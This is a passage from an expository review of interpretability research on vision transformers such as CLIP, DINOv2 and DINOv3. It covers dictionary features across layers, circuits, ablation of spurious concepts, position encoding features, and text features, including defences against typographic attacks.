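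Early features like the corner detector are easy to dismiss as meaningless because they may be active on a single patch of each image, which makes a gallery of whole images look random. Kim and colleagues therefore also show the most strongly activating patches.

People also rated whether features were interpretable, with individual neurons mixed in but not identified. The raters, who included 16 people from outside the field, found features more interpretable than neurons at every layer. Features become more complex with depth, but their interpretability scores were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle. Some middle-layer features responded to the gap between two objects or to vanishing points, which are hard to describe or to recognise from examples.

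The category counts are less reliable than these ratings. Kim and colleagues cross-checked the labels, which catches careless mistakes but not bias from expectations the labellers share. A labeller who expects lines in early layers and objects in late ones might call the same pattern a line at layer 1 and the edge of a table at layer 8. Hiding the layer number from the labellers would prevent this.

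### From lines to curves

Kim and colleagues also traced how features at one depth contribute to those at the next. For an earlier feature u, a later feature d and an output m, such as the score for a class, they estimate:

effect of u on m through d = (change in m per unit of d) × (change in d per unit of u) × (u − median of u)

Suppose feature u is 4 above its median for this image, each unit of u raises feature d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises the class score by 0.3. The estimated effect of u on the class score through d is 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The method averages each feature over all tokens to keep the calculation manageable. It then works backwards from the output and keeps the features with the largest effects at each layer. The result is called a circuit.

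One circuit builds a layer-3 feature for the upper half of a round outline. Features for colour contrast at layer 0 feed a line feature at layer 1, and line features feed a curve feature at layer 2. The layer-3 feature combines curves and lines. Earlier researchers described the same steps in InceptionV1, a convolutional network, which suggests that quite different architectures can learn to detect curves in a similar way.

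The evidence for curve features is stronger than for most others because Kim and colleagues tested them on artificial images. They drew curves at many angles and recorded how strongly each feature responded. Each feature responded most strongly to a particular angle, and together the features covered the full circle. This would have been less clear from photographs of wheels and plates, which contain much else besides curves.

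The circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple follows the expected order across more layers. Its features respond to green in layers 0 to 5, to round shapes in layer 6, and to round fruit in layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9 and persists to the last layer.

To check the method, Kim and colleagues kept only the features in a circuit and measured how much of the model's class score remained. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, 94% remained for the label-trained model, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP. Keeping randomly chosen features instead preserved 27% to 30%.

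The method finds features that matter for the answer, but the links it draws between features in different layers are only estimates. Removing a circuit's features at one layer weakened its later features by about 54%, but doing the same to random circuits weakened theirs by 31% to 36%, so much of the effect comes from disturbing the network in any way.

### The layer at which a concept can be removed

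If a concept is concentrated in certain layers, ablating it should work best there. Joseph and colleagues tested this in CLIP ViT-B/32 on two tasks that contain a misleading clue. The CelebA task is to classify people in celebrity portraits as male or female, and the clue is blond hair. The Waterbirds task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images of cut-out birds placed on new backgrounds, and the clue is whether the background shows land or water.

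At each layer, they selected the features whose average activation was higher on images with the clue than on images without it, by at least a set margin. They set these features to zero and measured accuracy on the group that CLIP classified worst. They chose the margin on separate validation images, using two rules. Under the strict rule, they sought the best accuracy both overall and in the worst group. The relaxed rule allowed a drop of up to 4% in other groups for a larger gain in the worst one.

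The table gives the highest worst-group accuracy that any dictionary achieved at each layer. Without ablation, worst-group accuracy was 77.8% on CelebA and 22.4% on Waterbirds.

| Layer | Hair colour, strict | Hair colour, relaxed | Background, strict | Background, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 79.4% | 82.8% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
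| 3 | 78.9% | 83.3% | 24.1% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 80.6% | 23.2% | 27.7% |
| 5 | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.7% | 36.6% |
| 6 | 80.0% | 81.1% | 22.4% | 33.2% |
| 7 | 81.1% | 84.4% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| 8 | 81.1% | 85.6% | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| 9 | 79.4% | 86.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 83.9% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 22.4% | 23.8% |

Under the strict rule, ablation worked best at layers 7 and 8 for hair colour and at layer 2 for backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features, such as a landscape, are easiest to separate in early layers, before they mix with other features. Localised features, such as hair, may be easier to separate in later layers.

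The strict results are too close to support this. All the worst-group figures for CelebA are multiples of 1/180 and the overall figures are multiples of 1/720, which fits four groups of 180 images. If so, the gain from 77.78% to 81.11% is six images, from 140 correct to 146. The number correct was 145 at layer 11 and 142 at the lowest-scoring layers. The Waterbirds figures fit a worst group of 642 images, with a gain of 14 images at layer 2 and 11 at layer 3.

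In every layer, removing random features under the strict rule left the CelebA figure at 140, while removing the selected features raised it. This is good evidence that the selected features affect the classification, but it is a poor basis for ranking the layers.

The relaxed rule produced larger gains and a different ranking of layers. Layer 9 was best for hair colour, with 16 more images correct, followed by layers 8 and 7. Layer 5 was best for backgrounds, followed by layers 3 and 6, while layer 2 ranked behind seven others. The best layers for removing backgrounds were still earlier than those for hair colour, but they were near the middle of the network.

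Two attributes from two datasets are not enough to establish a rule about diffuse and localised features. The choice of features may also matter. If most of the blond people in the CelebA training images are women, the selected features could include some for make-up or long hair, and removing those would directly affect gender classification. The best layer for removing a concept is also not necessarily the one where the network represents it most strongly, because later layers may rebuild the concept from whatever remains after an early ablation.

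Other studies have found diffuse features late in the network. *VisualScratchpad* reports features for scenes in the last layers of CLIP ViT-L. Kim and colleagues removed one misleading feature for each of seven classes from layer 9 of their label-trained model. One was for the houses and river that often accompany gondolas, and another was for the tennis courts and players that accompany rackets. The average score for telling true examples from images containing only the misleading clue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. Layer 9 clearly has features for backgrounds, but it may not be the best place to remove them, because Kim and colleagues didn't try the same concepts at other layers.

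These results are compatible if the network represents a background in more than one way. For example, an early feature could respond to blue, rippled patches and a late one to a lake, and removing either might help a classifier that confuses lakes with waterbirds. "Diffuse" describes how much of the image a feature covers, not how complex it is.

### When features form during training

Features need not develop during training in the same order as the layers of the finished network. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed a small vision transformer through 300 epochs (passes through the training data) as it learned to classify ImageNet images. They trained a separate dictionary on the class token at each layer and at many points in training.

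To find the same feature at another layer or epoch, the researchers compared how strongly features responded to a fixed set of images. Two features probably represent similar information if ranking the images by response strength gives a similar order for both. The researchers applied the original dictionary to the new activations, also searched a dictionary trained on those activations, and kept the higher similarity. They counted a feature as migrating if its average layer shifted by more than one over its lifetime.

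Most migration happened early in training and went towards earlier layers. Where movement was strongest, features shifted by an average of about 2.5 layers. Migration towards deeper layers never involved more than 4% of the features from any one layer and epoch. Deeper layers also stabilized sooner and more firmly than early ones. The pattern would be reversed if training perfected the early layers first and then built the deeper ones on them.

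This may be because the classification loss acts directly on the final class token. Late layers might learn a useful distinction first, and earlier layers might then start to compute part of it. Studying the class token could also contribute, since that token holds little information about the image in early layers. Patch features might settle in a different order.

Järve and colleagues also counted class-specific features, which respond at least twice as strongly to one ImageNet class as to any other, and group features, which respond more strongly to a few related classes.

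| Epoch | Class-specific | Group of related classes | Other | Class-specific share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 755 | 8% |
| 100 | 259 | 22 | 678 | 27% |
| 200 | 401 | 35 | 872 | 31% |
| 300 | 461 | 42 | 903 | 33% |

Most of the increase in the share of class-specific features came in the first 100 epochs. Class-specific features were not noticeably more or less likely to migrate than other features.

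The study doesn't establish when colour, texture or shape features form, because all of these would fall under "other". That category also contains features with no clear meaning, and a dictionary can produce features even from noise, so the 755 at epoch 1 are not necessarily simple visual patterns. To find out when each kind forms, researchers could repeat Kim and colleagues' tests with artificial curves at each stage of training. They would also need to study CLIP and DINOv2 separately, because Järve and colleagues followed one small model trained on class labels.

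### What early layers contribute later

A sparse autoencoder describes the contents of one layer but not where they came from. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, used a related method to connect the layers of CLIP ViT-B. A cross-layer transcoder imitates the step in each layer that processes tokens separately, known as the MLP. It turns the input of each MLP into sparse features, then uses the features from that layer and all earlier ones to predict the MLP's output:

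ŷⱼ = c₀ + c₁ + … + cⱼ

share of layer i = (cᵢ · ŷⱼ) / ‖ŷⱼ‖²

Here ŷⱼ is the predicted output at layer j, and cᵢ is the part of it from layer i's features. Suppose the prediction is (3, 4), with (3, 2) coming from the layer itself and (0, 2) from layer 0. Their shares are 17/25, or 68%, and 8/25, or 32%. The shares add to 100%, but a layer's share is negative if its contribution points against the total.

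For patch tokens, most of the prediction came from the layer's own features. For the class token, many layers contributed, several early ones as much as the layer itself or more. Chatzoudis and colleagues checked these contributions by removing parts of the prediction for the final layer of ViT-B/32. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, removing the most important source layer for each image lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four most important left it at 80.6%.

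Layer 0 also contributed a noticeable share to patch tokens at every later depth. Chatzoudis and colleagues write that this "may indicate" that edges and textures persist through the network. But their scores apply to whole layers, so they can't show whether the contribution came from edges and textures or from something else, such as colour or position.

Other explanations are possible. The prediction has no constant term, so features must supply even the part of an MLP's output that is the same for every image, and layer 0 may provide some of it. A transcoder can also use an early feature that predicts a later output even if CLIP doesn't use that feature to compute the output. Transcoders also imitate the MLPs less accurately for patch tokens than for the class token. On the CIFAR-100 images used for the layer-0 result, replacing the MLPs with transcoders for patch tokens throughout ViT-B/16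 lowered accuracy from 66.0% to between 56.6% and 62.4%, depending on the sparsity rule. Replacing them for the class token alone made little difference.

The Granny Smith circuit offers more specific evidence that features persist. For each feature in the circuit, Kim and colleagues looked for the next-layer feature with the most similar direction, and that feature was always in the circuit too. In most cases the strongest link also joined features with similar directions, as one would expect if the residual stream carries them forward.

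Between layers 3 and 4, two features seem to merge into a new one. Their cosine similarities to the new feature are 0.44 and 0.48, but their sum has a similarity of 0.62. A circuit can therefore contain both features that persist and features that merge, although this analysis covers only one photograph.

### Simple features in late layers

The simple-to-complex account works best as a limit on how early complex features can appear. A patch token at layer 0 has had only one attention step to take in information from the rest of the image, so a feature there is unlikely to detect a street scene. Simple features can appear at any layer, because information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

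Several late features are simple. Fry's dictionary for a late layer of CLIP has features for pixelation and chromatic aberration, and Daujotas found one for compression artefacts even in the pooled embedding. In Kim and colleagues' circuit for a tabby cat, features for stripes, animal fur and a cat's face appear at layer 9. The stripe feature may still be more complex than a line feature at layer 1. If it stays inactive on striped fabric, it represents cat stripes specifically.

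Labels can also make early features look more complex than they are. The same circuit has features labelled "whiskers" from layer 2 onwards. Whiskers are thin, roughly parallel lines, and a layer-2 feature with this label may respond just as strongly to grass or wires.

The measured trend from general to specific features can even reverse. Järve and colleagues calculated label entropy, which is low when a feature responds to few classes. In a network trained on a 10-class version of ImageNet, entropy was higher in the early layers, as the usual account predicts. With all 1,000 classes, it was higher in the deeper layers, which would make late features less specific. They suspect that the dictionary's size caused the reversal, because 960 features cannot include one for each of 1,000 classes, so a late feature has to cover several. If they are right, a larger dictionary trained on the same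 activations should restore the usual order.

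## Features for position on the image grid

Some of the simple features that Lim and colleagues found in the early layers of CLIP ViT-L respond to a patch's position on the grid rather than to what is in the picture. The model needs this information because attention on its own ignores the order of the tokens. Without position information, a photograph of a face would produce the same set of patch vectors even if its patches were rearranged.

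### Absolute and rotary encoding

In absolute encoding, the model learns one vector p for each place on the grid and adds it to the patch that starts there:

token at row r, column c = patch vector + p(r, c)

CLIP and DINOv2 both use absolute position encoding, which adds a position embedding to each patch token once, before the first layer. Later layers can keep, change or discard this position information in the residual stream.

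DINOv3 uses rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the token. In an attention layer, each token produces a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key sets how much the first token takes from the second. Rotary encoding splits these vectors into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's row or column. Suppose q and k are two such arrows from patches in columns a and b, φ is the angle between them before turning, and θ is the turn per column:

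q · k after turning = |q| |k| cos(φ + (a − b)θ)

With θ = 10°, the arrows for patches in columns 5 and 3 turn by 50° and 30°, which changes the angle between them by 20°. The change is also 20° for patches in columns 12 and 10, because it depends on the distance between the patches, not on where they are in the image. The model applies the rotations again in every layer.

### Bands of rows and columns

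Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, looked for position features in four Base-size models with absolute position encoding. One was DINO, and the other three, called supervised, AugReg and SAM, were trained on ImageNet labels with different recipes. SAM here refers to an optimisation method, not the Segment Anything Model. Each model has its own TopK dictionary of 3,840 features, with 64 active per token, trained on the residual stream after the second of 12 layers.

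The researchers averaged a feature's activation at each of the 196 grid positions over many images, which gives a 14 × 14 map. They then calculated:

row selectivity = (mean activation in the feature's most active row) / (mean activation over the whole grid)

Column selectivity is calculated the same way. For row selectivity, a feature with the same average activation everywhere scores 1, one confined to a single row scores 14, and one spread evenly over two rows scores 7. The shortlist for each grid position contained features that were more active there than elsewhere, and only the most row-selective and the most column-selective were kept. Many positions shared features, so only 18 to 24 remained per model.

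The supervised model has 20 position features, ten for rows and ten for columns. Nine of the row features each cover a band of one or two adjacent rows, and nine of the column features do the same for columns. The bands follow one another across the grid.

Row feature 3350 is active along a horizontal band, and column feature 1921 along a vertical one. The bands cross at row 1, column 5, so the two features together locate that patch. Nine bands of each kind allow 81 combinations for 196 positions, so knowing which two features are active would often leave a few neighbouring patches to choose from, though differences in strength could narrow the choice.

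An average map can't prove that a feature responds to position, because a feature for sky would also form a band near the top. Mannes and colleagues therefore shuffled the contents of the patches before the first layer but left the position vectors in place, so a patch of sky might receive the position vector for the bottom corner. After the shuffle, a sky feature would activate wherever the sky patches ended up, while a position feature would activate in the same places as before.

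In all four models, the features for row 1 and column 5 were active in the same bands whether the photograph showed cockatoos, a golf cart or a volcano. The bands stayed in place after shuffling. But the SAM model's row feature had a second band at row 12, and DINO's column feature was weak and diffuse.

### Removing the features

To test whether these features carry position, Mannes and colleagues removed them and measured how well a linear model could predict a token's exact position. They trained the linear model on shuffled images so that it couldn't use image content to predict position. In the supervised model, accuracy was 99.7% when the dictionary reconstructed the tokens with nothing removed. It fell to 22.9%, where chance is 0.5%, when they set the 20 position features to zero, but only to 99.1% when they removed 20 random features.

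Random features are an easy comparison, because most features are silent on most tokens. The position features are active on 14% to 31% of tokens, while the median for the dictionary is below 0.5%. The researchers therefore also removed random features that matched the position features in frequency and strength. The table gives the accuracy in predicting exact position, from a separate run with fewer images:

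| Edit | Supervised | DINO | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 100.0% | 96.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Matched random features removed | 100.0% | 96.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Position features removed | 16.6% | 5.9% | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Position features removed, reconstruction error restored | 67.2% | 84.4% | 93.2% | 57.0% |

The last row shows that the 20 or so features don't hold all the position information. The reconstruction misses 11% to 14% of the variance, and adding this error back restores much of the ability to predict position.

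The features do hold the grid-like arrangement of the tokens. Mannes and colleagues measured this with the spatial similarity–distance correlation (SSDC), the rank correlation between how similar two patches' vectors are and how close the patches are on the grid. It is near 1 if closer patches are consistently more similar, and near 0 if distance makes no difference. After two layers, the SSDC was between 0.47 and 0.76 in the four intact models. With the position features removed, it was at most 0.25, even with the error restored. The two measures can differ because exact position requires only a distinct label for each place, and neighbouring places need not have similar labels.

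Largely separate features encode row and column position. Removing the supervised model's row features lowered the R² for predicting the row from 0.99 to 0.51 and barely affected the column. Removing its column features lowered the R² for the column to 0.71 and left the row almost unchanged. The other models showed the same pattern, with larger drops.

### Giving patches the wrong position

Mannes and colleagues also tested whether the classifier uses the position features. They edited the features after the second layer, restored the reconstruction error so that nothing else changed, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. DINO has no classifier, which leaves three models:

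| Edit to the position features | Supervised | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Swapped with the same patch of another image | 80.8% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| Swapped with another patch of the same image | 56.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% |
| Set to zero | 61.5% | 56.6% | 65.2% |
| Matched random features set to zero | 76.6% | 75.3% | 79.1% |

The two swaps make a well-controlled comparison because both replace a patch's position features with real values from elsewhere, but only the second gives the patch a wrong position. The second swap lowers performance by 24 to 31 points more than the first. In one example, the prediction changed from coffee pot to water jug although no pixel had changed. In all three models, a wrong position also lowered performance more than a missing one.

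This may be because later attention layers use position to find neighbouring patches and combine them into shapes, which scrambled positions would disrupt for an object anywhere in the image. It doesn't mean that the classifier's output depends on whether a coffee pot is on the left or the right.

The features also account for only part of the model's dependence on position. Removing the position vectors before the first layer lowered the supervised model's accuracy to 24.9%, compared with 61.5% after zeroing the features. When the features were zeroed, the first two layers had already used the position vectors, and the reconstruction error still contained some position information.

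### Why the method fails on rotary models

The same approach did not work on two rotary models. In a Base model trained on ImageNet labels, passing the tokens through the dictionary alone raised SSDC by up to 0.214, so the effect of removing features would be hard to separate from the effect of the dictionary. In DINOv3, removing 22 features lowered SSDC from 0.948 to 0.863, well short of the 30% drop that Mannes and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum for a useful edit.

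They also found no features resembling row or column bands. The highest selectivity was 3.4 in the label-trained model and 1.8 in DINOv3, while the selected features in the absolute models averaged 5.2 to 9.8. They conclude that rotary models contain no comparable features.

That conclusion holds for bands, but the selectivity formula would miss other kinds of position feature. For example, a feature's activation could rise in equal steps from 0 in the first column to 13 in the last. Its mean would be 6.5, so its column selectivity would be only 2, even though its activation identifies the column exactly. A feature equally active over the whole left half would also score 2.

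DINOv3 seems to contain gradual signals of this kind. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, found individual output dimensions in DINO models, including DINOv3, that rise or fall across the grid almost regardless of the image. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026), in *INSID3*, found that DINOv3 patches on the left of one image tend to match patches on the left of another, even when the contents are unrelated. They passed an image of random noise through the encoder and removed the 500 strongest directions in its output from other images. At the loosest tolerance, this raised the share of corresponding points that DINOv3 matched correctly across images from 59.8% to 66.4%, but raised DINOv2's share by only 0.3 points.

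A better search for position features in DINOv3 would therefore score each feature by how well its strength predicts the row or column, instead of by how narrow its band is. It would also need a dictionary that preserves the arrangement of the tokens, unlike the dictionary for the label-trained model.

### Editing the rotations

Mannes and colleagues instead switched off the rotations, which introduces no reconstruction error. Each attention head in a Base model rotates 32 pairs of numbers, 16 by row and 16 by column. After four layers of the label-trained rotary model, a linear model could predict a patch's row with 65.5% accuracy and its column with 62.6%. Without the row rotations, row accuracy fell to 7.8%, close to the 7.1% expected by chance, while column accuracy was 63.4%. Switching off the column rotations had the opposite effect.

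A patch's row can be predicted even in a model that receives only distances between patches. The border of the image appears to provide a reference point. A patch on the left edge has no neighbours to its left, and this difference can reach other patches through attention. Across the four rotary models tested, predictions after four layers were 95% to 100% correct for patches in an edge row or column and 14% to 56% correct in the centre.

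Position information can also return after it is removed. When the researchers switched off all rotations in the first six layers and restored them in later layers, 50% to 71% of the lost SSDC returned by the last layer. In the absolute models, no later layer adds position again, so after the ablation at layer 2, accuracy in predicting exact position never recovered by more than 1.5 points.

Certain attention heads contribute most to the recovery, and several restore mainly row position or mainly column position. The most important head in the last six layers matters mainly when the early rotations are off. Switching off its rotations as well lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.2 points in otherwise intact models.

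Being able to predict position from a token is not enough to establish how a model uses position. In a transformer trained with both position encodings, turning off the rotations slightly improved a linear model's accuracy at predicting exact position, from 85.1% to 88.6%, but reduced the transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%.

### Position in CLIP

Mannes and colleagues did not test CLIP, but CLIP uses absolute position encoding, so it is reasonable to guess that its early layers have features for row and column bands. The examples from Lim and colleagues fit this guess, although they did not test those features by shuffling the patches.

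Pawlowsky and colleagues did include CLIP, though they measured only its output. They used 100 microscope images of materials, most of which look much the same from edge to edge, so that sky or ground could not reveal a patch's position. For each image they trained a linear model on about 2.5% of the patches and predicted the coordinates of the rest. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction:

| Encoder | Position encoding | Labels or captions in training | R² |
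|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | absolute | no | 0.76 |
| DINOv3-S+ | rotary | no | 0.97 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | absolute | yes | 0.07 |
| CLIP-B | absolute | yes | 0.12 |
| EVA02-B | rotary | yes | 0.09 |

CLIP's output contains little position information that a linear model can use, but this is weak evidence about its early layers. The supervised model studied by Mannes and colleagues has clear bands after two layers, where exact position is almost perfectly predictable. Accuracy falls to 8.1% by the start of the last layer. If CLIP loses position information in the same way, dictionaries trained near its output, as most published ones are, would show few position features even if the early layers had many.

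In the table, training seems to affect how much position information remains at the end more than the type of encoding does. Pawlowsky and colleagues think self-supervised models, which learn without labels or captions, preserve it better, but there are exceptions. The encoder of the Segment Anything Model scored 0.77, and although it began as a self-supervised model, it was later trained under supervision to outline objects. In the other study, exact position could still be predicted with 91.3% accuracy at the start of the label-trained SAM model's last layer.

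Software for exploring dictionaries can also hide position features. Lim and colleagues' tool removes the top 2% of features by activation frequency and by mean strength when it groups features for display, because features active on most images are hard to interpret from examples. A position feature is likely to be among those removed. Repeating the shuffling test on an early layer of CLIP, without this filter, would settle whether that layer has row and column bands.

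### Left, right and bottom in DINOv2

In Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionary, features that activate often are generally weak, while rare ones can be strong. Three features are unusual because they are active across the whole dataset, at fairly low strength. One marks the left of the image grid, one the right and one the bottom.

These features come from near the end of the network, where position is represented differently than in earlier layers. Fel and colleagues trained a linear model at each layer to identify which of DINOv2's 256 grid positions a token came from. Each model has one weight vector per position, and they measured how many dimensions these 256 vectors effectively occupy. Averaging the tokens at each position over a million images gave a similar result.

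In the early layers, the vectors occupied many dimensions and the predictions were nearly perfect. After layer 8 accuracy fell sharply, and by the final layers the vectors lay close to a two-dimensional plane. A simple formula for this late stage, with fixed vectors m, u and v, is:

position part of a token ≈ m + r × u + c × v

Moving down a row adds u, and moving right by a column adds v. Each step is small, so variation in the image content can easily obscure the exact row or column. The approximate position can still be recovered, which explains how Pawlowsky and colleagues could predict coordinates well from DINOv2's output. This also fits Cuttano and colleagues' finding that removing position information in DINOv2 helped only a little, because a signal can be easy to extract but too weak to dominate comparisons between patches.

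*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar flat sheet in DINOv2, where neighbouring positions stay adjacent at every layer. In a model trained on labels, the sheet collapses almost to a line by layer 5. The study plots the positions in three dimensions, so it could miss the extra dimensions that Fel and colleagues measured in the early layers.

Three features are nearly the fewest that could describe such a plane. Fel and colleagues list left and right among the pairs of features with almost opposite directions, and these two cover both ends of the horizontal axis. The bottom feature alone could cover the vertical axis if zero strength on it represents the top of the image and the rest of the reconstruction supplies the vector for that edge. This would explain why there is no feature for the top, but Fel and colleagues did not test it.

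They also did not shuffle the patches, so the bottom feature might respond partly to ground or floors, which usually appear at the bottom of a photograph. A purely visual explanation is less likely, because Pawlowsky and colleagues found that DINOv2's output contains position even for microscope images, which show no ground. Running the dictionary on shuffled photographs or on noise would test the three features directly.

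### Do dense features fit the assumption of sparsity?

A feature is called dense if it is active on a large share of tokens. Fel and colleagues regard their three position features as a departure from strict sparsity, the assumption that each vector is a sum of a few features from a long list. Taken literally, this assumption allows dense features, because it limits how many features are active on one token, not how often each feature is active. Their dictionary averages 8 active features per token, and a position feature can be one of them on every token.

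Sparsity is expected because superposition depends on overlapping features seldom being active together, but a feature that is active nearly everywhere is active alongside all the others. It also leaves fewer of the 8 places for other features. If left, right and bottom features were each active on half the grid, they would take up an average of 1.5 places.

An experiment on a language model suggests that dense features come from the activations themselves, not from a fault in dictionary training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) defined dense features as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of all dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and trained a new dictionary on what remained. The new dictionary had very few dense features, whereas removing the directions of an equal number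 of other features did not have this effect. Some of the dense features tracked how far a word was from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, and many formed opposite pairs, like left and right in DINOv2.

The row and column features of Mannes and colleagues are also dense by the 10% definition, but they suit a sparse dictionary better than the left, right and bottom features do, because only the features for a patch's own row and column have to be active. In DINOv2's late layers, position is closer to a pair of coordinates. Every patch has a value for both, and it is possible but awkward to split these coordinates into features that switch on and off.

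One remedy would be to subtract the average vector at each grid position from the tokens at that position, then train the dictionary on the remainder. The averages would have to come from a varied set of images, or from noise, because ordinary photographs tend to have sky at the top and ground at the bottom, and the averages would include some of that content.

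## Features for text in the image

Photographs often contain writing, such as shop signs, product labels and watermarks. A feature that activates on these images could be responding to lettering in general, to a particular letter or word, or to a subject, whether pictured or named in writing. The top-activating images often don't show which. If they all showed bottles labelled "cola", for example, the feature might respond to labels, to the word or to the drink.

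### Lettering, words and subjects

The Italy feature in Fry's class-token dictionary seems to detect Italy partly from text in the image. One of its top images shows Italian writing. Another shows a dog, and probably ranks so highly because it has a watermark with a web address ending in ".it", although Fry did not test this by cropping out the watermark.

There is better evidence for the tennis feature. The image that Fry generated to activate it contains the letters "ATP", for the Association of Tennis Professionals. The letters appeared while software was adjusting the image to raise the feature's activation, so they probably help activate it. A photograph containing the letters would be weaker evidence, because they might just be on a banner behind the player.

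Thasarathan and colleagues found text features in SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned from images and captions. Their shared dictionary covers patch tokens from SigLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and they looked for features active almost only in one of the three models. One SigLIP feature responds to the letter C. Another responds to star shapes and to all or part of the word "star" on a bottle cap and a sign. A third responds to musical instruments and printed notes.

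The star feature is the clearest example of a feature that responds to both an object and its written name. Printed musical notes are associated with instruments but don't name them. Even for the star, activity on the letters could come from a star drawn beside them, because patch tokens exchange information. Qin and colleagues report a similar mixture in their sparse version of CLIP, where the top images for "dog" and "cat" include photographs, logos and written text.

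Three test images would distinguish the possibilities. For a feature that seems to be about stars, the expected results are:

| What the feature responds to | Scrambled letters | The word "star" | A star without writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lettering | active | active | inactive |
| The word "star" | inactive | active | inactive |
| Stars, drawn or named | inactive | active | active |

### Typographic attacks

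A typographic attack adds writing to an image to make a model misclassify it. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the class name whose text embedding is closest to the picture's embedding. Writing "goose" on a photograph of a cat can move the picture's embedding close enough to "goose" to change the answer. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues demonstrated typographic attacks on CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021).

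Joseph and colleagues describe several later defences. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau learned a transformation of CLIP's output. PAINT fine-tunes CLIP on images with added text, and Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix puts a learned token before each class name. None of these requires knowing which part of the image encoder processes text in the image.

The same three groups also made the usual test sets. RTA-100 has 1,000 images in 100 categories. Disentangling, from Materzyńska and colleagues, has about 180 photographs of everyday objects with sticky notes, and the PAINT set has 110.

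### Removing text features from CLIP

Joseph and colleagues looked for text features in the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, using a dictionary of 49,152 features. They stamped a word on every image in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and selected features by the rule they had used for hair colour and backgrounds:

(mean strength on stamped images) − (mean strength on clean images) > 1

They then added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected one. This produced 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Setting them to zero made CLIP more accurate on all three test sets:

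| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| 495 features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.7 percentage points. The gain on Disentangling is large, but the four-point gain on PAINT amounts to about four photographs because the set is so small.

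The selected features may not all be about text. A feature for tigers might also respond to the word "tiger", and removing it would weaken the attack too. The first step is unlikely to select such a narrow feature. If the stamped words were spread evenly over the 100 classes, only one image in 100 would carry the word "tiger", so the feature's mean strength on those images would have to rise by 100 to raise the overall mean by 1.

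The rule could select a broader feature more easily. Suppose half the classes are animals, and an "animal" feature has a strength of 6 on every image that contains an animal or an animal's name. Its mean on clean images is 3. On stamped images it is also active on half of the non-animal photographs, so its mean rises to 4.5 and the rule selects it.

The second step could add more features for objects, because a cosine of 0.2 is a loose match. The published examples of selected features have top images with lettering, and removing all 495 selected features barely affects the recognition of ordinary objects, which suggests that object features are a minority. But Joseph and colleagues did not test the selected features on unlabelled photographs of the named objects. They also did not compare removing these features with removing random ones, as they had for hair colour and backgrounds.

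The experiment also can't show where CLIP processes the writing. Patch tokens can't affect the output after the last attention step, so the improvement must come from editing the class token, which already contains information about the word.

### Attention heads that respond to writing

Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and can pass different information between tokens. The Base model has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for the heads that carry information about text in the image to the class token.

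In the first experiment, linear models predicted the object or the stamped word from the class token at each layer. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half, and exceeded 99% at the last layer in all five sizes of CLIP.

To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs. They then scored each head on each photograph and added up the results:

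score = (class token's attention to text patches) / (class token's attention to all patches)

If a head directs 60% of the class token's attention back to the class token, 30% to text patches and 10% to other patches, its score for that photograph is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. In the Base model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. Word accuracy rose sharply only after these heads.

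Hufe and colleagues tested the heads in descending order of score and selected those whose removal improved accuracy on stamped images. They stopped when removing the next head would have lowered accuracy on clean images by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. They selected 8 of the 144 heads in the Base model and at most 10% of the heads in the larger models.

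One of these heads, head 5 in layer 6, seems to respond to lettering in general, including text that wasn't stamped on images for the experiment. It directs more of the class token's attention to patches when an image contains stamped text. Ordinary ImageNet photographs fall into two groups by the same measure, and the group with more attention to patches contains incidental text such as watermarks and copyright notices.

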